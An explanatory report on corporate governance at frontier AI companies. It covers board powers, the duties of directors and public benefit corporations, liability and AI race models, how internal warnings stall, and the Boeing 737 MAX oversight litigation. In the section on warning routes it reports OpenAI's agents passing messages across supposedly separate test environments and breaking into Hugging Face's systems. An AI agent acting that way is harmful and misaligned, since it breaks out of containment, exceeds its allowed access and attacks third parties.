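# How AI company boards weigh risk against profit, and what happens to internal warnings

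## What boards do at AI companies and how a warning can reach them

A board of directors oversees a company, appoints and removes its chief executive, and is legally accountable for it. At frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, directors oversee decisions to train and release systems that could earn a great deal of money and do great harm. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's company xAI in February 2026, all face such decisions. Engineers and researchers are usually the first to notice a danger, but they work several levels below the board and may never have met a director.

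Anthropic's finances are the easiest to see because it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, up 47% from the previous quarter, and a value of about $1.1 trillion at the offer price. Those figures come from the company's filing and the terms of the sale. Anthropic has also committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which it must pay for whether or not it releases a new model. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within a year. OpenAI has not yet listed. Investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, and press reports of higher prices since then rely on unnamed sources. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic has warned that its technology could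 one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people.

### What directors do, and what they leave to executives

Most directors work part-time. They meet a few times a year to approve strategy, budgets and large deals, set the chief executive's pay and, when things go badly, find a replacement. Executives run the company between meetings. They hire the researchers, decide how to test a model and usually decide when to release it. Legally, the directors could make any of those decisions themselves. Delaware law, which governs OpenAI and Anthropic, places the whole business of a corporation under the board's direction, so a majority of directors could vote to stop a release. In practice, such a vote happens only if somebody puts the question on the agenda.

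Whether a warning reaches the board depends partly on the company's safety framework, the published rules on which safeguards each model capability requires and who decides. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's framework has the Safety Advisory Group, a staff body, judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. Not For Private Gain is a campaign by lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who opposed the company's restructuring, so it is not neutral, though it documents its claims closely.

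Boards do much of their detailed work in committees of a few directors each. An audit committee reviews the accounts and often the main risks, a compensation committee sets executives' pay, and a nominating committee proposes new directors. OpenAI and Anthropic have each added a safety committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. KSL reports that Anthropic's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

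An independent director is not an executive of the company and has no major financial tie to it, so they can question the chief executive without risking their livelihood. The California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to oppose OpenAI's change of corporate form on terms that included a majority of independent directors on the for-profit company's board, and only independent directors on its audit, compensation and nominating committees. However, the board itself decides who counts as independent. In 2026 David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined the board. Not For Private Gain sees a possible conflict of interest because both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The OpenAI Foundation pointed to their experience of leading global institutions when it announced them.

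Stock exchange rules also favor independent directors, but Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", where one holder or group has most of the votes for directors, from several of its independence rules. SpaceX and Anthropic both qualify. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee, and Fortune (2026) notes that SpaceX may do without a majority-independent board.

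Even independent directors get most of what they know about the company from the chief executive's staff. The chair and the chief executive set the agenda, and executives write the papers and give the presentations. At SpaceX, Musk is both chair and chief executive. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president and also chairs its board, and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings is lead independent director. Outside directors go to the lead independent director when they want to press a point without management. OpenAI has an outside chair, Bret Taylor, and under the California agreement the head of its safety committee receives all the information that regularly goes to the company's board.

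That last right covers only what management has already sent up. OpenAI's nonprofit parent may also ask for staff, research and access to models, and the parent's board makes the final decision on what it reasonably needs. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence, as of September 2026, that the parent employed anyone to help with oversight. Transformer wrote in *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* that the parent's directors largely defer to the chief executive, Sam Altman.

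### What the law asks of directors

Suppose a board approves a release, the model causes a disaster, and shareholders sue the directors over the losses. The court will start from the business judgment rule, which presumes that the directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest. Judges will not consider whether the release was wise unless the shareholders rebut that presumption, for example by showing that the directors stood to gain personally or that the board never looked at the information it had. Shareholders who can't do this will normally lose, however badly the release turned out. Judges defend the rule by saying that they are poor at running businesses, and that directors who had to pay for every risk that failed would stop taking risks.

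Directors who receive an internal warning, discuss it and go ahead are in a strong legal position because they were informed. If the warning never reaches them, they have made no decision for the rule to protect, and a separate oversight duty applies. That duty requires them to set up some way of learning about central risks and to act on warning signs.

The purpose directors must serve depends on the kind of organisation. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, they owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its shareholders. They may spend heavily on safety, and courts will rarely object, but they must justify the spending by its benefit to the company's long-term value. Directors of a nonprofit, which has no shareholders, owe the same duties to its charitable mission, and the state's attorney general enforces these duties.

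A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic is one, and its purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity," as quoted in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Delaware's statute protects informed and disinterested balancing decisions much as the business judgment rule protects other board decisions. Only shareholders can sue directors over the balance they strike, not the people the purpose is meant to benefit. Directors may therefore hold a model back at shareholders' expense, but the law seldom compels them to. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, cited in Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit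 Trust*, expects the real test to come when public benefit gets costly.

OpenAI combines the two forms. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Delaware News (2025) lists conditions from that state's attorney general, including one that requires the Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters and bars them from considering stockholders' financial interests. On paper, this is a much stricter duty than Anthropic's. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly described which decisions it counts as "safety and security" ones, so the scope of the duty is uncertain.

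### Who appoints and removes the directors

A director has reason to listen to whoever can end the appointment. The table shows who holds that power in late 2026.

| Company | Who appoints the directors | Who can remove them | What the board may decide about an AI release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (OpenAI Group) | The OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation, at any time; shareholders by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in twelve months | May stop any release, weighing only the mission on safety; the Foundation's safety committee can also halt one |
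| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a majority; shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of votes, the rest | Each group, the directors it elects | May delay or drop a release at shareholders' expense, after balancing the interests involved |
| Alphabet (owner of Google DeepMind) | Shareholders; the founders' ten-vote shares carry about half the votes | Shareholders | May stop any release, under ordinary duties to the company and its shareholders |
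| Microsoft | Shareholders, one vote a share | Shareholders | As at Alphabet |
| Meta | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares carry a majority | Shareholders, in effect Zuckerberg | As at Alphabet, though Zuckerberg could then replace the directors |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Holders of Class B shares, chiefly Musk, a majority; all shareholders the rest | Class B holders for their majority; in effect Musk for all | May stop a release, but cannot remove Musk over it |

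OpenAI's *Our structure* mentions only the Foundation's power to replace directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) reports that the company's certificate of incorporation also gives shareholders this power, and warns that investors could use it against directors who seem too attached to the mission. The Foundation's control over the Group means less while nearly the same people sit on both boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was for a time the only director who sat on the Foundation's board but not the Group's. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has since joined him on the Foundation's board, and the Foundation says Christiano will attend the Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

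Accounts differ on who chooses the seven members of Anthropic's board. The Tech Portal reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects four. According to Head Topics, the trust elects three and shareholders elect three, while the trust nominates the seventh with the consent of the nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. If so, the founders could block the nominee who would give the trust its majority. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to change the directors, who could then decide on the dismissal.

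SpaceX has gone furthest in protecting its chief executive. Its prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), put Musk's share of the votes after the June listing at about 82.4%. Wang and Binnie (2026) report in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* that only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chair. Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School told them that companies usually leave that decision to the board, and that controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board. Investors have little recourse in court. Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company* reports that Texas law lets SpaceX block suits by shareholders who together hold less than 3% of the stock, and that an arbitration clause rules out class actions.

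Microsoft is the only one of the six companies where ordinary shareholders could vote out the whole board without the consent of a founder, a trust or a parent company. Where a founder controls the vote, outside shareholders can raise a concern for years without getting the company to act. Meta resisted activists who raised child safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

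### The routes a warning can take

An employee usually takes a warning to a manager, who tells an executive, who decides whether the directors need to know. The warning can stop at any point along the way without anyone acting in bad faith. As early as May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, were passing messages between test environments that should have been separate, but the team did not grasp what this meant. On June 27, staff linked suspicious agent activity to a particular test and advised that stopping it "was not required." In July, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain, which set out this sequence, could not determine whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier failures. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

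An employee can instead go to a safety team or to a staff committee that reviews releases. The people there understand the problem but may lack rank. If the team only advises, and its head reports to the executive who wants the release, that executive can overrule an objection, and it goes no further unless company rules let the team report directly to the board.

Going straight to a director skips all of this, but it is open mainly to senior people who already know one. If the director checks the warning with the chief executive, that may expose the source. If the director raises it at a meeting without checking it first, the other directors may dismiss it as hearsay. The director has only one vote, so the warning goes no further if most of the board does not want to pursue it.

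Some companies accept anonymous messages through an internal reporting channel, an official way to raise a concern outside the line of management. Since 2002, American law has required listed companies to have one for accounting complaints, overseen by the audit committee. What happens to a warning about an AI model depends a lot on who reads it. A company lawyer may treat it as a personnel dispute and close the file without telling the board. The sender is also easy to identify if only one person on a team of six ran the test, and a sender who stays anonymous may be unable to answer the follow-up questions that would make the warning convincing.

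The remaining routes are through a regulator or the press, and the warning then reaches the directors as an official inquiry or a headline. Both routes can fail. A confidentiality term, or a non-disparagement clause forbidding criticism of the company, can keep a former employee quiet, and a regulator may have no power over conduct that is dangerous but lawful. California's attorney general does have regular access to OpenAI, whose senior staff must be available to meet the office every quarter. Outsiders sometimes learn of a problem before the company does. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public and reported it to law enforcement.

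A warning can also reach the full board intact and change nothing. If the directors read it, question the executives and approve the release anyway, their decision is the kind the business judgment rule protects.

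## Why a board may accept a risk that outsiders would refuse

A launch can be a good bet for a company but a bad one for society, even when the directors are honest and have the right numbers. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion. A launch will earn it $20 billion if all goes well, but has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm instead. The victims can sue, but they cannot collect more than the company has, so it can lose at most $100 billion. The company's expected gain is therefore $18.8 billion (99% of $20 billion minus 1% of $100 billion). Society bears the whole harm, so its expected loss is $80.2 billion (1% of $10 trillion minus 99% of $20 billion).

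The company breaks even when the chance of disaster is about 17%, while society breaks even at about 0.2%. Directors who look only at the company's value could therefore approve a launch with more than 80 times the risk the public should accept.

The economist Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how people and companies behave when they cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that costs the victims $100,000 the same as one that costs them $30,000. Shavell also describes an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build the plant even if it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

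A company's financial reason to be careful depends heavily on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell shows that under this rule a company with very few assets takes no care, and that companies take more care as their assets grow. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes the care the court requires pays nothing. This gives even a company that could never pay for the whole harm a stronger reason to be careful. But because a careful company owes nothing, it has no financial reason to abandon a launch that is too dangerous at any level of care.

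The gap between 17% and 0.2% arises only because the harm is a hundred times the company's value. If the harm were 100 or less and the company always had to pay for it, the company's break-even point would match society's. The example also counts the company's 20 as society's whole gain, which understates the benefit of a product that helps people. If customers and patients gained another 980, society would break even at about 9%, and a 1% risk would be worth taking. With total benefits of 5,000, society would accept a risk of up to 33%, and the company would be more cautious than society. Whether AI companies take too much risk therefore depends partly on how much good the technology will do.

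Finally, the example assumes that directors care only about money. Directors of a public benefit corporation have wider duties, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out for investors. Some disasters would also kill the directors themselves. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Liability would not deter directors from risking extinction, since no court could award damages afterward, but fear for their own lives might.

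### The race argument

Directors who see that a launch is bad for society may still approve it because they expect a rival to launch anyway. Suppose the rival is less careful, and its launch would carry a 2% chance of the same disaster. If the company can keep the rival from launching by going first, society faces the company's 1% risk instead of the rival's 2%, and launching is the lesser evil. If the rival launches regardless, society faces both risks, about 3% together, and the company has made things worse. Every company in the race can argue that a less careful rival will lead if it stops, but the argument is good only if going first holds the rival back.

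The race also changes the company's calculation. If staying out would let rivals take half its value, the board is comparing the launch with 50 instead of a safe 100, and launching has the higher expected value whenever the chance of disaster is below about 58%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that government officials could reason similarly and come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

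*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of disaster.

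A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the team's "enmity" towards the others. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that *n* teams all choose the same safety level *s*, and that no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ measures how much capability counts. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to that team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss are equal at the equilibrium *s* = μ/(*en*), where no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Safety falls as the number of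 teams or the enmity between them grows. It rises with μ, because cutting safety gains a team less when capability counts for more.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Safety level in equilibrium (never above 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(*en*) | 0% |
| Only its own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 33% |
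| Everyone's capability | The leader chooses its lead over the second team, divided by *e* | 42% |

More information raises the danger because some teams learn that they have a reason to cut corners. A team that knows its capability is low knows it has little chance unless it skips precautions. When all capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind takes few precautions, however capable both are. But when μ and enmity are both low, full information can be safer than private knowledge, though ignorance is still safest.

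Other models are more favorable to openness. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two profit-seeking firms can watch each other and change speed at any time, whereas the teams in the older model choose once. A disaster ends both firms' profits. When the shared risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, endless racing is no longer an equilibrium, and firms that are level can hold back together. Secrecy makes that restraint harder to maintain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states rather than firms, finds that information can increase or decrease competition, since rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less. A board considering a pause therefore needs to know whether rivals would see it and pause too.

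*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a "takeoff", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab counts only the danger to its own stake. The takeoff lasts 18 months when the labs race, but would last 69 under a common rule on how much computing goes into research. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow only part of the way. The figures are illustrative, and Gan takes several of them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

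### Lenders, shares and the chief executive's account

If the company in the first example owes 80 of its 100 to lenders, its shareholders own only 20. They gain 20 if the launch succeeds and lose 20 if it fails, so they break even at a 50% chance of disaster. Lenders who expect this will charge more or write limits into the loan, but they do so to protect their own money rather than the public. In a bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets usually get paid before accident victims.

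Anthropic's computing commitments add to the pressure to launch. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, reports commitments of $111 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports a further commitment of up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. Delaying a model delays revenue that would help pay these bills. Anthropic is not desperate for that revenue, though, because at the end of June 2026 it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, most of the $141.1 billion it had raised.

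Staff often hold options, which let them buy shares later at today's price. If the launch lifts the company's value from 100 to 120, the options pay. If the company collapses, the holders don't use them. On the options alone, an employee can expect to gain from the launch unless disaster is certain. Employees who are about to sell shares, as OpenAI's were in November 2023, also have reason to dislike any board decision that might scare off the buyers. A director who owns shares breaks even at the same 17% chance of disaster as the company. A director without shares gains nothing directly from the launch, but may still want to be reappointed.

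Anthropic has tried to separate voting power from financial interest. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors using special shares that carry no economic rights, and the voting shares Anthropic is creating for employees carry none either. According to thezvi, employees get those votes almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, which gives more say to people who have given up part of their gain. However, on thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

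Directors also depend on the chief executive for the probability. Suppose the chief executive tells them that the risk is "well under 5%." Any figure below 17% leads to the same decision for the company, so it has no commercial reason to pay for a better estimate. For society, the right decision changes between 0.1% and 1%, and "well under 5%" covers both. The chief executive's estimate may therefore be honest and precise enough for the company's decision, but too vague for society's. Directors also rely on the chief executive to tell them how close the rivals are, which they can rarely check. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a narrow lead makes a team cut its precautions.

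### Why grave warnings are hard to pick out

Suppose employees raise 200 warnings a year, of which 2 are grave. A safety team screens them, forwarding 90% of the grave ones and mistakenly forwarding 10% of the rest. On average, the board receives 1.8 grave warnings and 19.8 others a year. Even with a good screen like this, directors who investigate every warning they receive will find nothing seriously wrong about eleven times out of twelve. After a year of that, they may well read the next warning less carefully.

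If a stricter safety team passed on only 1% of the lesser warnings but still 90% of the grave ones, the board would see about four warnings a year, nearly half of them grave. But a stricter team will usually reject more of the grave warnings too. If it passed on only half of them, one grave warning a year would never reach the board. The number of false alarms worth accepting depends on how large the harm could be. Eleven wasted investigations cost little compared with a harm of 10,000, but the company can lose only 100, so it has less reason to pay for them.

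After a disaster, investigators find the memo that predicted it and ask how anyone could have missed it. This question is prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. The investigators are reading one memo, while the directors had 22 and the safety team had 200. The bias is especially likely in famous cases of ignored warnings, because few people write about warnings that came to nothing. It is fairer to judge the directors by what else they had in front of them at the time and how much time and money it would have taken to check the warning.

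Judging by results can also be unfair to the person who warned. If an employee correctly says that a launch has a 1% chance of disaster, such launches will go well 99 times out of 100, and each time colleagues will remember the warning as a false alarm. Managers who judge warnings by what happened next will end up ignoring people whose estimates were right.

### The case for trusting companies to restrain themselves

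The worked example leaves out much of what restrains a company in practice. A company can lose customers, staff and the goodwill of regulators over an accident far smaller than the one in the example, so it has reason to take precautions, and some of those may also prevent larger accidents. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which outsiders may find out that a developer has ignored safety. If they do, customers refuse its product and it earns nothing. But the paper assumes that customers would refuse, and the little evidence from 2026 does not support this. In the quarter when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI, according to thezvi, who attributes this largely to the quality of the models. This is one commentator's reading of one quarter, so it can't settle the question.

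Customers have a strong interest in avoiding everyday failures. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Competition generally leads those businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may spend too little because it does not collect the full value of the improvement. Tsoy expressly excludes catastrophic risks. Customers also have less reason to press for safety when the harm falls on somebody else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of people depicted in fake intimate images, and notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

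Liability deters a rich company more than a poor one. A company as valuable as Anthropic could pay for almost any ordinary accident, and CBS News reports that Anthropic has told investors it could be sued over harm its models cause. The judgment proof problem arises only when the harm exceeds the company's assets, though a disaster would also shrink those assets. Governments could require companies to carry insurance. Shavell found that this works if insurers can observe a company's precautions and base premiums on them. If they cannot, the insured company may take less care than before. Nobody yet has a settled way to measure how safe a frontier model is. Governments could also require companies to hold minimum assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, notes that this may shut out some companies that should be allowed to operate.

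Another plausible argument is that revenue pays for safety research, much of which needs the newest models. Its strength depends on how much of that revenue a company spends on the research and how much the research achieves. Gan assumes that racing labs put 5% of their computing into safety and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Raising the share to 25% at every lab lowers that chance to 53.6%, while slowing them all to the common pace lowers it to 4.1%. Different assumptions would change these numbers, but in this model extra time reduces the risk far more than extra computing for safety.

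Theoretical models give some support to the claim that a careful leader is better than a careless one. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that is far enough ahead chooses total safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models competing states, finds that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile waits until it catches up before using a risky technology. Both results depend on the leader staying far ahead and using its lead to be careful. OpenAI paused training and shelved a release in 2026, but Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and thezvi reads its filing to mean that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

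*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Paired participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but raised their own risk of a setback. The researchers predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but found no significant difference between maximums of 60% and 90%. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so and when they had fallen behind. Those who were ahead tended to be more careful, though this result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Winners had, on average, made more unsafe choices than losers. The participants were individuals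 whose unsafe choices put only themselves at risk, so the results may not carry over to boards. If they do, the more careful company may be less likely to win.

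## Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

Boeing's directors, like those of AI companies, had to weigh a profitable product against the danger to other people, and the record of how they did it is unusually full. Two new 737 MAX jets crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders obtained the board's minutes, papers and emails and sued. A Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, then traced what the directors had asked about safety while Boeing was rushing the aircraft to market, and in 2021 she let the shareholders' claim go ahead. In 2026 she dismissed another suit, brought after a later accident. Between the two rulings, Boeing had overhauled how its board learns about safety risks.

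### A warning from the factory

Ed Pierson, a retired naval officer, was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the 737. In *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (2019), he told Congress that late parts threw the factory into disorder early in 2018. Unfinished jobs rose to more than ten times the normal number, and often fewer than 10% of aircraft left the line on time. Planned overtime more than doubled, mechanics worked out of sequence, and recorded quality problems rose by over 30%. Boeing still raised output from 47 to 52 aircraft a month in June and planned to reach 57 in 2019.

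On June 9, 2018, Pierson skipped several levels of management and emailed Scott Campbell, the executive in charge of the 737 program. He recommended shutting down the line so that workers could finish the aircraft safely, and wrote that for the first time in his life he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing plane. Campbell replied that safety and quality came before the schedule, but did not take up the proposal. They met on July 18. Pierson recalls telling Campbell that the military had stopped operations over smaller safety problems, and Campbell answering, "The military isn't a profit-making organization." Campbell promised to collect the overtime figures and to have engineering and quality staff look for risks that customers should know about. Pierson recorded that promise in an email the next day and retired voluntarily on August 1. To his knowledge, Boeing never acted on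 his recommendations.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on October 29, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had built the aircraft in Renton that summer. Pierson spent weeks asking Boeing's communications office to connect him with the employees supporting the investigation, and on December 19 he wrote to Dennis Muilenburg, then chairman and chief executive. Muilenburg passed the letter to the general counsel, Michael Luttig, who called Pierson in January and told him that every 737 in service had been thoroughly inspected after manufacture and that Boeing had seen no issues in the rest of the fleet. Pierson asked for a team from outside the program to study the production data and talk to the workers. On February 14, 2019, an assistant general counsel, Padraic Fennelly, replied that Boeing had considered his information and found nothing in its data to suggest hidden quality or safety problems.

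Five days later, Pierson wrote to the board. He had received no answer by March 10, when Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people. He wrote again on March 12 to tell the directors that he was going to the regulators. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, interviewed him in June but told him in August that his concerns were outside its role in the MAX investigations.

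Pierson had used nearly every route open to him, including a letter to the directors, and senior people did respond. But by his account, the company never sent anyone to the factory to find out whether he was right. After the first crash, lawyers checked his complaint about wiring, fatigue and missed inspections against the company's existing data, even though part of his point was that overworked people make mistakes and leave paperwork incomplete.

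### What caused the crashes

Pierson had warned about how Boeing was building the aircraft, but the fault at the center of both crashes was in its design. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft carried two. On both flights the sensor in use sent a false reading, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The Lion Air crew's manual did not mention MCAS.

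Investigators for the House transportation committee found a 2015 email in which a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS left the aircraft vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing still certified the design.

Pierson argued that the factory could still have contributed to the crashes, because nobody had explained why sensors on two nearly new aircraft had failed. The evidence is weak in the Lion Air case and disputed in the Ethiopian one. Before the fatal flight, Lion Air's mechanics had replaced the original sensor, which Boeing later confirmed was faulty. Indonesian investigators concluded that a Florida repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement. Ethiopian investigators blamed electrical faults dating from production, but the NTSB disagreed and thought an object, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor. According to Fox Business' *Boeing 737 whistleblower*, Boeing called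 any link between factory conditions and the crashes "completely unfounded."

If the board had taken Pierson's advice and stopped the production line, Boeing might therefore have built better aircraft without preventing either crash. With both problems, though, an employee had put a serious safety question in writing, and Boeing had no dependable way to get such questions to its directors.

### How the oversight duty developed

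When a disaster damages a company, shareholders who blame the directors usually bring a derivative suit, which is a claim on the company's behalf, so any money recovered goes to the company. The board normally decides whom the company sues, so the shareholders must first show that at least half of the directors could not judge the matter impartially. One way is to show that those directors face a substantial likelihood of being liable themselves. Most oversight cases end at this stage, before either side has called a witness.

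The duty is named after *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had pleaded guilty to a federal crime over payments to doctors who referred patients. Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement, but wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" to exercise oversight would make them liable.

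In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty while ruling for the directors of a bank that had failed to report suspicious transactions. Directors breach the duty if they fail altogether to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore its reports. The court classed both breaches as disloyalty rather than carelessness. This matters because most Delaware companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but a charter cannot legally excuse disloyalty. Disloyalty of this kind is very hard to prove, however. Shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, and even gross negligence is not enough.

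For years almost every such claim failed. Then, in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court revived a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Blue Bell had managers responsible for hygiene, and government inspectors visited its plants. But no board committee oversaw food safety, the board had no regular time for discussing it, and managers who learned of positive listeria tests had no instructions to tell the board. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. It said directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor food safety themselves and could not rely on regulators and managers to do it.

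The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, extended the duty to officers in *McDonald's* (2023). Shareholders had sued the restaurant chain's former head of human resources over sexual harassment at the company. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers must watch for serious problems in their own area and report them upward. In a second ruling that year, he dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the warnings. He applied the business judgment rule to the quality of their response.

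### What the judge found in 2021

Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas (2021) placed the September 2021 *Boeing* decision in a series of cases in which the Court of Chancery allowed oversight claims over product safety to proceed. Zurn largely followed *Marchand*, which had treated food safety as critical to an ice cream maker. She reasoned that aircraft safety was plainly critical to Boeing, so she examined what the board had done to monitor it.

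Zurn examined the board's committees, its agendas and the information it received. The audit committee was responsible for overseeing risk but concentrated on financial risk, and no committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety. The full board did not regularly set aside time for safety, and when directors discussed the MAX, they mostly heard about its production schedule, sales and costs. Management was not required to report safety problems to the board, and employees had no channel for sending it safety complaints. Executives chose when to send reports, which tended to contain good news. The directors argued that they had dealt with safety through general risk reviews and that federal regulators had certified the aircraft. Zurn answered, as the court had in *Marchand*, that satisfying a regulator did not amount to oversight by the board.

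The shareholders also claimed that the directors had ignored the warning from the first crash. Muilenburg first wrote to the board about the crash roughly a week later. The directors held their first call 25 days after the crash, on November 23, and attendance was optional. They discussed the crash at a formal meeting in December. In February they put off any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished theirs. Meanwhile, they largely accepted management's assurance that the aircraft was safe. After the second crash, the lead independent director, David Calhoun, told interviewers that the board had met very quickly after the first. Zurn treated the contrast between Calhoun's account and the board's actual response as a sign that the directors knew what they should have done.

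The judge decided only that the shareholders' factual claims, which she had to assume were true at that stage, were enough for the case against the directors to continue. She did not find the directors liable. The claim against Boeing's officers did not go forward. In their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors stressed that she had ruled on a partial record. They were confident that the full record, including complete transcripts of what Calhoun had said, would support them. No court tested this, because the parties settled in November 2021.

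The settlement was worth $237.5 million. The directors' insurers paid it to Boeing, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. Relatives of the dead got nothing from it and had to rely on their own lawsuits and on the compensation that Boeing agreed with federal prosecutors. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, lists the changes that came with the money:

- an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors
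- a safety organization within the company that reports to the chief engineer and to that committee
- regular safety reports to the committee and the full board
- at least three directors with experience of aviation, engineering or product safety
- different people as chair and chief executive

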